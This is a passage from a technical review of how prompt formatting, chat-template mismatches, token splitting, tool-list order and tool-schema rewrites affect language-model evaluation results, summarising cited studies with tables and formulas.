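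On this benchmark, notation has a small effect on GPT-4o, as it already did on GPT-4-1106-preview. The comparison with GPT-4-32k is limited because the two groups wrote their prompts differently, and because the score of a model that solves nearly 90% of the problems has less room to vary. Thureck and colleagues also had a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite the problem descriptions, and the pass rate fell to 74.8%. Rewriting a description can change the task, so this drop isn't a format effect.

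Reported effects are larger for tables. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language that separates a prompt's content from its style, so that a developer can change a table's syntax without touching the data. When the researchers varied the style of prompts that ask questions about tables, the effects differed from model to model, and some models' accuracy rose more than ninefold.

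Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ninefold rise means the worst style scored about 11% or less. A model that scores so low is probably failing at something basic, such as finding the right cell or writing an answer that the scorer accepts. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how bad the worst style was, and gives little idea of what a developer would gain by switching between two sensible styles.

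None of these studies repeats the comparison on a frontier model from 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the retest covers only Python problems. The large effects on code translation and tables may also have shrunk, but these studies don't show whether they have.

### Questions without a right answer

Spread and flip rate can be calculated only for questions with a correct answer, which excludes questions about opinions or values. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of objective multiple-choice questions with three sets of belief-style questions, including the Political Compass Test and items from the World Values Survey. It covers models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families but does not name the exact versions, so it is hard to tell how current the results are.

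Instead of accuracy they measured consistency. For each question and each kind of change, this is the share of variants that received the model's most common answer:

consistency = variants with the most common answer / all valid variants

| What changes | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answer options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Separators, spacing, casing and field layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
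| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Layout changes altered the answer more often than paraphrases did, for both objective and belief-style questions. They also affected belief-style questions much more than objective ones, whereas near-synonyms affected the two about equally. A likely reason is that a model that knows the right answer to an objective question will give it under most layouts, while a belief-style question has no right answer to keep the response stable. Agreement scales also have neighbouring options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and a move between them counts as a full change of answer.

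The figures for option order need more caution. A question's most common answer occurs at least as often as its correct answer, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 therefore means that the models got fewer than half of the objective questions right with the options reordered. Weak models could score that low, but the same figure could arise if the scorer compared the chosen options' letters rather than their content, because a model that followed an option from A to C would then look inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues report that they tracked the correct option through each reordering, but belief-style questions have no correct option to track. Accuracy under each order would show which explanation is right.

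When only the prompt's layout changed, about a quarter of the answers to belief-style questions differed from the model's most common answer. Surveys of a model's values therefore cannot rely on a single prompt.

### Field order and the delimiter between examples

The order of a prompt's fields could plausibly matter, because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it. It can therefore use a question while processing a long passage only if the question comes first.

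The studies above hardly test changes to a prompt's layout. Kamal and colleagues included changes to field layout in their format category, but combined them with changes to separators, spacing and casing. HumanEval's original prompts usually put the explanatory note before the examples, but four of the 164 put it after. Thureck and colleagues put the note first in every reformatted prompt, so their comparison moves it in only those four problems.

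The delimiter between examples is the string that separates one solved example from the next, such as a blank line or a row of hash signs. If the same string also separates the fields within an example, the model has no clear sign of where an example ends. It may answer the question and then invent another example, which a strict scorer could mark as wrong.

Sclar and colleagues varied the string that joins fields, and Kamal and colleagues included such strings in their format category, but neither group reports the separate effect of the delimiter between examples. The nearest result is an anecdote from a 2023 post by Armen Aghajanyan, cited by He and colleagues. Aghajanyan saw MMLU scores in the 40s rise by 6 to 10 points on an internal model when the option labels had brackets around them. A proper test would change only the delimiter and count replies that run on into an invented example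 separately from wrong answers.

### When the serving template differs from the training template

A chat template can go wrong even when the prompt's author changes nothing. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents a case involving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. An engineer ran the model on vLLM and sent it the 4,000 requests in Moonshot's tool-calling test. A call counts as valid if it parses and matches the tool's definition.

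| Where Kimi K2 ran | Calls attempted | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |
| vLLM, before the repairs | 248 | 218 | 88% |
| vLLM, after the repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |

Most of the missing calls had a single cause. A setting in the template adds the opening of the assistant's turn to the end of the prompt. For security, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template function lists by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all argument, so vLLM dropped it without warning. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a structured reply. To find the fault, the engineer rendered the prompt separately and sent the finished string to a lower-level interface that applies no template, and most of the failures disappeared.

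Another fault appeared only in longer conversations. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted the empty string into a list containing an empty piece of text. Kimi's template expected a string, so it printed the list into the prompt, including its brackets and quotation marks.

The conversation history could also cause tool calls to fail. Past tool calls in Kimi K2's history should have IDs of the form `functions.search:0`. If the history came from another system and had IDs such as `search:0`, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser required the full stop, so it discarded the otherwise valid call. Moonshot's own service renames old IDs before the model receives them.

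The repairs raised the number of valid calls more than fourfold. (The post reports 971 valid calls in its text and 1,007 in its table.) But the share of calls that were valid fell, because the model attempted many more calls. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service blocks these with constrained decoding, which this vLLM setup lacked, so the remaining gap is not evidence of a template fault.

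A stray space is harder to notice than a missing marker. It can change how the tokenizer encodes the text around it, giving the model a sequence that was rare or absent in training. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, warns that a missing line break or a trailing space can cause "significant degradation in model performance" after reinforcement learning, but it gives no figures.

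The mismatch can arise because Poolside's reinforcement learning keeps the exact tokens the model produced in earlier turns, while a production service rebuilds the conversation from a list of messages. To catch differences, Poolside renders the conversation history through the production template after each turn the model generates and checks that the result matches the stored text exactly.

A faulty parser can produce the same symptoms. Poolside found that one of vLLM's parsers was written for streamed output that arrives one token at a time. When two or more tokens arrived together, the parser could drop whatever followed a marker, which made it look as if the model had misused its special tokens.

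### Markers split into ordinary tokens

Serving software can also treat a special token, such as a turn marker, as ordinary text. The tokenizer may then split it into several tokens that spell the same characters. The prompt still looks correct on screen, but the model doesn't receive the single token it was trained on.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, studied a related problem, in which a prompt's text stays the same but the tokenizer splits it in an unusual way. They ran three models on 20 benchmarks and measured how much of its normal score each model kept.

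| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that scored higher with normally split text also kept more of their score when the text was split unusually. An unusual split can even improve results. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers from the right instead of the left, Llama's accuracy on addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. These results cover unusual splits of text in general and don't measure what happens when only the turn markers break.

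The study offers evidence on why a template matters. Base models produced gibberish when their prompts came one character at a time. To find out which part of later training fixes this, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 1 billion parameters in several ways and scored its replies by the share of words found in a list of 10,000 common English words. The score was 0.786 with the usual chat template and 0.0698 when they removed the template from both training and testing, so that the reply directly followed the instruction.

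This result shows that the model needed some boundary between the instruction and the reply to learn to write normally after a strangely split prompt. It does not show what happens when a server leaves out the template, because the template was absent in training too. The plain words "Question" and "Answer" also worked as a boundary, so it did not have to be a special token. A template was not enough by itself. When the researchers cut ordinary replies in two and used the first part as the "instruction", the score was only 0.181.

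Their explanation is that both base and instruction-trained models read split words as misspelled. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat such words correctly about nine times in ten, but neither could reliably tell them from real misspellings. A base model imitates the supposed mistakes because it continues the text in the same style, while a model trained on separate turns has learned that its reply need not resemble the instruction.

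### Removing the template from a trained model

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of the chat template. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on conversations in the usual template, then evaluated it both with the template and with the bare instruction.

| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned, with template | Fine-tuned, without template |
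|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| HumanEval | 25.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.7% | 74.0% | 79.1% |
| MMLU | 54.1% | 48.7% | 48.8% |

On every benchmark except MMLU, removing the template moved the model's score most or all of the way back to the base model's, or past it. Much of what the model gained or lost in fine-tuning seems tied to the template. This also explains why a mismatch can raise a score. A HumanEval problem, for example, is the beginning of a Python function, which suits a base model's tendency to continue the text.

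The markers themselves were not essential. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned and tested the same base model on bare instructions, it scored 43.6% on GSM8K, slightly more than the model trained and tested with its template. For mathematics and following instructions, using the same format in training and testing mattered more than which format was used.

### Less variety under a chat template

Templates also make a model's answers more alike, an effect that accuracy benchmarks don't detect. Yun and colleagues gave five instruction-trained models nine creative and open-ended tasks, with and without the chat template. For six tasks, the models wrote ten replies to each prompt, and the researchers measured the average distance in meaning between pairs of replies. For the other three, the models produced 1,024 items of news, travel suggestions or book recommendations, and the researchers measured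 how evenly these covered different topics, places or titles.

Variety was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of story beginnings, removing the template doubled the distance between Llama-3-8B's replies from 0.19 to 0.38. When asked for random news under the full template, a model produced mostly science headlines, while the bare request produced a mixture that included sport, health and politics. Making sampling more random increased variety in both conditions but did not close the gap. Replacing the markers with meaningless strings increased variety only a little, and plain-text labels for the user and the assistant still reduced it.

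These comparisons can't separate the effect of removing the template from the effect of using a format the model wasn't trained on. Some of the extra variety could also be poorer answers. In a test on 805 general questions, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model gave better answers with the template than without it. The version that Yun and colleagues trained on bare instructions is more informative, because it was trained and tested in the same format, without markers.

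That version gave more varied replies than the template version on all six tasks scored by distance in meaning. On two question-answering tasks it was even more varied than the mismatched model. But on two of the three story tasks, it showed only about a fifth to a third of the mismatched model's gain in variety, so both explanations seem to be partly right. If a developer removes the template to get more varied stories from an existing model, some of that variety probably comes with a loss of quality.

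### How a new special token gets its first values

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts. Special tokens that mark turns, reasoning and tool calls are rare or absent in general text, so their embeddings may still have arbitrary starting values when the model is first given conversations that contain them.

Poolside gave these tokens random embeddings before the main training and left those embeddings unchanged until chat training began. This caused no trouble in Laguna XS.2 (33 billion parameters). In Laguna M.1 (226 billion), the mismatch between the random embeddings and the trained ones made training unstable, and some of the model's specialised subnetworks stopped working.

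The remedy was to start each new token from the average of the ordinary tokens that spell its name. If the name splits into k ordinary tokens with embeddings e₁ to eₖ, then

e(new) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

For example, the embedding of the marker that opens a block of reasoning starts near the embeddings of the pieces of the word "think". Poolside then trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps before resuming normal training.

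Poolside reports that this gave the most stable training and the lowest rate of formatting errors in tool calls from the start of training. It gives no error rates, and it describes the averaging and the 100-step warm-up as one strategy, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The report also doesn't establish that the difference lasted to the end of training. The result is most useful to people who add tokens to an existing model and see malformed calls early in training.

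### One model from several providers

Anyone may host an open-weight model, and each host has its own software, template and settings. Moonshot built its tool-calling test to compare hosts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a fixed set of prompts to another provider and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks how each response ended and whether the tool calls were valid.

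In Moonshot AI's November 2025 *K2 Vendor Verifier* results for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its Turbo service made 1,984, and Fireworks, an independent provider, made 1,703. All the calls were valid, so a test of validity alone would have found no difference. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the difference of 255 calls between Moonshot's standard service and Fireworks. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is at most about 61.

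Templates are only one possible cause of this result. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of users' frequent reports of odd benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings. The Kimi team then made its own service enforce the right settings, but still found widespread differences between its service and those of other providers. Its newer set of checks includes long mathematics problems, because short tests can miss errors that build up over a long output.

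*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing models, reports that some providers may also run a model at lower numerical precision without disclosing it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that providers differ in context length, safety filters and how they implement the interface. The compar:IA site first ran open models without a system prompt, but one of them, Chocolatine, needed a custom one to perform comparably.

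A difference between two providers is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity to the template. The vLLM case is much stronger evidence, because the engineer could inspect the faulty prompts and trace specific failures to them. Published scores for hosted models should include the provider and the date.

### Checks for a template mismatch

These checks would have caught most of the faults described above:

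- Compare the token IDs that reach the model with those from the developer's own template. They should be identical, and each special token should have a single ID.
- Look at the end of the prompt. For most chat models, it should stop just after the opening of the assistant's turn.
- Render the prompt separately and send it to an interface that applies no template. If the results improve, the server is probably applying the template incorrectly.
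- Test a conversation that contains an empty message, an earlier tool call and earlier reasoning. Several of the faults in Kimi K2's setup could not appear in a single question.
- Search the raw output for correct calls that the application never received. These point to the parser, not the template.
- Send the same requests to the developer's own service with the same sampling settings, and compare how often the model calls a tool. Run that service twice for a baseline.

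## Reordering the list of tools

The order in which a scaffold lists its tools normally carries no information, but it can still affect which tool a model calls. How much harm this does depends on the tools in the list. If the list contains five weather services from different providers, the order may affect which one the model calls to find the temperature in Paris, but any of them can answer the question. If the list contains one weather service, a calculator and a translator, only the weather service can answer, so the model makes an error if reordering the list leads it to call another tool.

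When the tools are interchangeable, every pick is right, so the flip rate can be zero no matter how much the model's picks change. An evaluator therefore has to count how often the model calls each tool and how often it calls the tool in each position. When only one tool is right, the evaluator moves that tool through the list and measures accuracy at each position.

### Rotating the list

To tell a preference for a tool from a preference for a position, the evaluator has to show every tool in every position. Five tools can be arranged in 120 orders, which is too many for most budgets. Cyclic rotation needs only five. It moves the first tool to the end of the list and repeats this until the original order would return:

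```text
A B C D E
B C D E A
C D E A B
D E A B C
E A B C D
```

A full set of rotations of the tool list puts each tool in each position exactly once. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) rotates whole groups of tools in this way, so that the order does not determine which group an agent learns to use first.

Rotation does not balance the relative order of the tools. A comes before B in four of the five lists, but before E in only one. Suppose a model calls only A or B, and always picks whichever is listed first, regardless of their definitions. It will call A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that A's definition makes the model more likely to call it. Adding the five rotations of the reversed list solves this problem, because every tool then comes before every other in five of the ten lists. Even then, A is only ever next to B or E. A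 fresh random order for each query avoids both patterns on average, although it balances the positions only approximately.

### Why shares by tool can hide the bias

Suppose five tools are interchangeable and an evaluator runs 100 queries under each of the five rotations of their list, for 500 calls in total. In every rotation, the model calls the tool listed first 60% of the time and the others, in list order, 15%, 10%, 8% and 7%.

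| Order shown | Calls to A | Calls to B | Calls to C | Calls to D | Calls to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 60 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| B C D E A | 7 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| C D E A B | 8 | 7 | 60 | 15 | 10 |
| D E A B C | 10 | 8 | 7 | 60 | 15 |
| E A B C D | 15 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each tool ends up with exactly 20% of the calls. If the evaluator publishes only those shares, the model appears unbiased, even though tool A will get 60% of the calls from a developer who always lists it first.

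The total variation distance measures how far a set of shares is from an even split. For K tools or positions with shares p₁ to p_K, it is

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − 1/K| + |p₂ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|)

The distance is the fraction of calls that would have to move to make the shares equal. It is 0 by tool and ½ × (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.13) = 0.40 by position.

A model that always calls tool A, wherever it appears in the list, has a distance of 0 by position and 0.80 by tool, the maximum for five tools. Measuring only by position would miss this preference, so the evaluator needs both numbers. Sampling error also pushes the distance above zero. If a model picked tools uniformly at random, the distance measured from 500 independent calls would still average about 0.04.

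### Two copies of one tool

The simplest test of interchangeable tools is to give the model the same tool twice. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) did this for BFCL requests that need a single function, using two tools with identical descriptions and arguments. It counted a tool as used only if the model called it with correct arguments.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
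|---|---|---|
| Used the first tool | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Used the second tool | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Used at least one | 81.0% | 76.7% |

GPT-4.1's first two figures add up to more than the third because it sometimes called both tools. By subtraction, it called both on 12.8% of requests and the second tool alone on only 0.8%.

Part of this preference could be for the name that ends in 1, since these experiments usually add "1" to one tool's name and "2" to the other's. When Faghih and colleagues later tested edited descriptions, they ran each pair in both orders. Otherwise, a useless edit to the first tool's description would have looked highly effective.

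In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model had to call exactly one of two tools with identical listings. Both models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, or roughly 86% to 14%.

Not all models favor the first tool listed. In an earlier exploratory experiment with two neutral listings, Wang found that DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 21%. Moving a tool to the top of the list could therefore make some models call it less often.

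### Five providers of the same service

Real tools that do the same job have different names and descriptions, so a model can favour a tool and a position at the same time. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, built a benchmark to measure both. They grouped services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, into ten clusters, each with five services that perform the same task, such as weather forecasting or translation. For each cluster, GPT-4 wrote 100 queries that all five services could answer, and the researchers checked the queries by hand. Each model saw every query with all five rotations of the tool list, and each time it wrote brief reasoning and then made at most one call.

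The table gives the distance from an even split, averaged over the clusters and three runs.

| Model | By tool | By position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |

For DeepSeek, half of the calls would have to move for each position to be called equally often. All the values are far above what chance alone would produce, but they don't show which positions a model favours. A model that nearly always called the last tool would have as high a position score as one that nearly always called the first. Blankenstein and colleagues report that the models tended to favour earlier tools.

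They also average the two distances into one score for each model, which is harder to interpret. A model that always calls the first tool has distances of 0 by tool and 0.80 by position. A model that always calls the same tool has the reverse. Both score 0.40, but shuffling the list would help only with the first model, by giving each tool an equal share of its calls.

In most clusters, a model had either a strong preference for a tool and a weak one for a position, or the reverse. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that calls the same tool in all five rotations automatically spreads its calls evenly over the positions. The pattern also fits the idea that position matters most when no tool stands out.

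Researchers only partly understand why models prefer particular tools. The most consistent predictor was how closely a service's description matched the query in meaning, but a regression on seven features of the services explained less than 40% of the variation for every model. Exposure during training also affects these preferences. Further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service raised that service's share of calls from 0.6% to 12.8%.

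They also tested random orders to check whether cyclic rotation had distorted the results. With GPT-3.5-turbo, no service's share changed by more than about ten points. This suggests the general pattern holds, but ten points is half of the 20% each service would get in an even split, so rotation alone is too imprecise to compare services with similar shares.

### Filtering the list and picking at random

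Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy uses a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to select from the list only the tools that can answer the query. A program then picks one of these at random and gives the main model only that tool. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the distance by tool fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and the distance by position from 0.422 to 0.079.

The remedy works only if the filter is accurate. Each of the 1,000 test queries had eight candidate tools, two to five of them suitable. Almost all (99.6%) of the tools the filter kept were suitable, but it dropped about 11% of the suitable ones.

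The omissions matter most when few tools are suitable. For queries with two suitable tools, the filter kept both only 54% of the time. It kept 77% of the suitable tools overall and never included a wrong one, so in the other 46% of cases it must have kept exactly one. The random draw then had only one option, so the filter determined the choice. Because the filter is also a language model reading an ordered list, it could have its own position bias. Blankenstein and colleagues acknowledge that bias can persist if the filter is biased.

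A random draw also makes sense only if the tools are interchangeable. If one provider is cheaper or faster, the program should use that information. If the aim is only to stop one provider from benefiting from its place in the list, shuffling the list is simpler and needs no second model.

### When only one tool is right

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much more reassuring results when they tested list order in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They used a list of 15 tools, most of which do clearly different things, such as translating text and giving the weather. They tested the original order, its reverse and three random orders. Instruction-trained models with 4 billion or more parameters chose the right tool nearly 100% of the time, wherever it appeared in the list. Accuracy occasionally dropped when a tool with a longer name came last. Gemma 3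 1B made more mistakes, but they were spread across the list.

The researchers also examined the models' internal states, which are long lists of numbers. For each tool and each order, they averaged the state at the last token before the model's answer, then calculated how much of the variation in these averages was due to the tool and how much to its position.

| Model | Due to the tool | Due to its position | Ratio |
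|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.3% | 3.6% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.6% | 3.9% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 15.0% | 3.3% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 17.6% | 3.6% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 3.5% | 4.9 |

The ratio describes the model's internal states, so it does not mean that the tool matters four or five times as much as its position when the model makes a choice. About 80% of the variation in those states is due to neither factor. Some of the variation that the table attributes to the tool may reflect the topic of the request, since requests about the weather call for the weather tool. The accuracy figures are more relevant to the model's choice, but they are based on few calls. If they come from the same two requests per tool, each position had only ten calls per model, and one error would lower its accuracy by 10 points.

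Accuracy can depend heavily on order when a wrong tool looks attractive. Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano pairs of tools in which one could do the job and the other had too low a numeric limit but came with a sentence of praise. One request was to email 120 recipients, and the praised tool could send to only three. When both descriptions were in prose, nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time, and its preference for the first position became a 71-point preference for the second. These figures imply that it picked the capable tool about 14% of the time when that tool came first and about 85% when it came second.

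If the unsuitable tool instead covered the wrong region or language, nano never picked it, and order had no effect. Replacing the prose with separate fields for the limits, and removing the praise, reduced the preference for the second position from 71 points to 20 and raised correct picks to 88%. Wang chose these breakdowns after seeing the data, and the numeric cases cover only four applications, so another test should confirm them before anyone relies on the exact figures.

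The reassuring result is also less reliable for long lists of tools. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) placed the right tool among randomly chosen others in lists of 8,000 to 120,000 tokens, at five depths from near the top to near the bottom. The right tool's position affected accuracy more in longer lists, and the best position differed from model to model. Most of the other tools were unrelated to the request, so the models probably had trouble finding the right tool rather than choosing between similar ones. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long lists.

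Reordering shorter lists also hurt weak models' performance. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) reports that shuffling the tools cut an open DeepSeek model's success rate from 41% to 27% on one set of tasks, while GPT-3.5's changed by only about 3 points.

### A shuffle that helped where tools did not

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool order in a more realistic setting. The benchmark has 361 tasks on a simulated computer. At each step, an agent can click and type or call a tool for the application it is using. The benchmark normally lists the tools alphabetically. Shuffling them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 20.5% to 22.7%.

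| Tasks | Alphabetical | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| A tool makes the task more efficient (250) | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| No tool makes the task more efficient (111) | 9.9% | 18.0% |
| All (361) | 20.5% | 22.7% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that order has a substantial effect, but the evidence is weak. If the two results came from single, independent runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, more than the observed difference of 2.2. Using the same tasks both times reduces that error somewhat, but Jia and colleagues ran their main experiments three times because the results fluctuated.

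The whole improvement came from tasks for which the tools offered no gain in efficiency. The agent completed 17.1% of those tasks without calling any tool, up from 8.7%. This accounts for all of the gain, so a better choice of tool cannot explain it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the order of the descriptions may hint at other ways to solve a task, but they did not test this. Testing several more random orders, each more than once, would show whether the improvement was due to chance. In the same set of experiments, giving the agent all 158 tools at once lowered its accuracy to 15.5%, a larger change than shuffling produced.

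### Order as a tie-breaker

Most of these findings fit together if position adds a fixed advantage to whatever else makes a tool attractive. Suppose that a model chooses between two tools. Let f be how much better the right tool fits the request, and b the advantage of being first, both measured in log-odds. Then

P(right tool, listed first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f + b))

P(right tool, listed second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f − b))

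When the two tools are identical, f is 0. The first tool's 86% share in Wang's test then gives b = ln(0.86 / 0.14), or about 1.8. In the next table, b stays at that value and only f changes.

| How much better the right tool fits (f) | Right tool first | Right tool second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical tools) | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 76.6% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

The same position bias can therefore decide nearly every choice between identical tools, yet lower the score by only 1.5 points when one tool is clearly better. This would explain why Faghih and colleagues found a large effect of order while Wu and colleagues found almost none. So near-perfect accuracy on a list of very different tools is weak evidence of how the model will choose between two similar ones.

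A study of newer models supports the same idea, though it reordered records rather than tools. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash customer-service tasks in which the agent could usefully look up either of two reservations or orders first. Without further guidance, reversing the list lowered the share of runs that began with the record originally listed first by 63 to 98 percentage points. When the instructions said which record to check first, the models followed them almost every time in either order.

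*Maya a1* (2026), which studies a different kind of model and the order of answer options, also found that most of the answers that changed with the order had low confidence. A minority of high-confidence answers changed too, so low confidence does not explain every change.

GPT-5.4-nano favoured the first of two identical tools by 72 points, but it favoured the second position by 71 points when the weaker tool carried praise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position with neutral listings. A fixed advantage for the first position cannot explain either model's behaviour. In long lists, position affected accuracy even though most of the other tools were irrelevant. Position bias can also be weak when there is no right answer. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose from 48 song titles in random order, and most of the language models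 showed little preference for any position.

An evaluator could test the tie-breaker explanation directly by starting with two identical tools, making one less suitable in small steps (for example, by lowering the number of recipients it can email), and running every pair in both orders. If position is only a tie-breaker, the gap between the two orders should shrink steadily towards zero as the tools become more different. If the gap changes sign along the way, as nano's results suggest it might, the model must be combining position with the descriptions in some other way.

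## Changing tool definitions and tool-call syntax

Besides reordering a tool list, a developer can rewrite the tool definitions, for example by merging several tools into one, or change the syntax the model uses to call tools. Some of these changes lower performance far more than a new heading or separator does, but several of the largest reported effects come from tests that changed something besides the layout.

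### One tool under several schemas

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues use the term "schema bias" for differences in a model's success across tool schemas that allow exactly the same actions. They measured it with 168 simulated tools from 12 domains, such as home heating, calendars and car navigation. They wrote nine rules, called operators, for rewriting a schema.

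One of the tools sets a thermostat. The listing shows it before and after four of the rewrites, with the correct call for heating the upstairs to 21 degrees.

```text
Original
  tool   set_thermostat(zone, mode, temperature)
  call   set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)

Merged
  tool   execute(operation, set_thermostat::zone, set_thermostat::mode,
                 set_thermostat::temperature, set_temp_range::heat_to, ...)
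  call   execute(operation="set_thermostat",
                 set_thermostat::zone="upstairs",
                 set_thermostat::mode="heat",
                 set_thermostat::temperature=21)

Split
  tools  set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone, temperature)
         set_thermostat_mode_cool(zone, temperature)
         ...
  call   set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone="upstairs", temperature=21)

Nested
  tool   set_thermostat(options)
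  call   set_thermostat(options={zone: "upstairs", mode: "heat",
                                 temperature: 21})

Transaction (five tools, five calls)
  calls  begin_set_thermostat()                      returns "t1"
         set_set_thermostat_zone(txn_id="t1", zone="upstairs")
         set_set_thermostat_mode(txn_id="t1", mode="heat")
         set_set_thermostat_temperature(txn_id="t1", temperature=21)
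         commit_set_thermostat(txn_id="t1")
```

The merged tool replaces all 13 tools for home heating. Splitting replaces the thermostat tool with five tools, one for each mode. In the transaction, nothing takes effect until the final call, and the model has to copy the ID from the first result into every later call.

The next table gives the success rate of one small model, Qwen3-4B, under the main schemas.

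| Operator | What the model sees | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original tools of one domain | 77% |
| Merge (whole domain) | One tool for all the domain's functions | 36% |
| Merge (by class) | Twelve tools, one per domain, for all 168 functions | 66% |
| Split (by listed value) | Values such as "heat" in the tools' names | 76% |
| Split (by number range) | One tool for low temperatures, another for high | 76% |
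| Nest arguments | Arguments inside an extra object | 77% |
| Rename | All 168 tools, each with its domain's name in front | 70% |
| Strip descriptions | Names and arguments only | 78% |
| Reorder arguments | Temperature before mode and zone | 78% |
| Transaction | Separate calls to open, fill in and confirm an action | 28% |
| Reference resolution | An extra tool that turns "upstairs" into a reference | 77% |
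| Schema discovery | A tool that lists the functions, and another that runs them | 7% |

Liu and colleagues made 31 new schemas by applying the operators in different ways. They tested nine open models on all 32 schemas, including the original, and two closed models on 13.

### What the equivalence checks cover

Each of the study's 2,748 tasks is a request with a known set of one to six correct actions. For each schema, a program translated the correct actions into that schema's calls, ran them, and checked that they produced the same actions and the same final state as the original. About 50,000 checks exposed three errors in the conversion code before the models ran, and none afterwards.

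The scorer compares the executed actions with the correct ones. If a call does not fit the schema, the simulated environment rejects it with an error message, and the model can try again.

These checks establish that a correct sequence of calls exists under every schema, but not that every schema gives the model the same information for finding that sequence. Removing the descriptions takes information away, and schema discovery withholds it until the model requests it. These schemas permit the same actions, but they are not strictly format variants.

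### Small effects inside a tool, large ones from merging

Nesting a tool's arguments, reordering them or removing the descriptions changed the success rate by at most 4 points for each of the nine open models. Replacing the tools' names with codes such as `fn_1748c5` lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 54% to 27%, but changed every other model's by at most 3 points. Names and descriptions seem to substitute for each other, since most models could choose the right tool with either one missing. Splitting tools also did little harm, even when the schema had over ten times as many functions.

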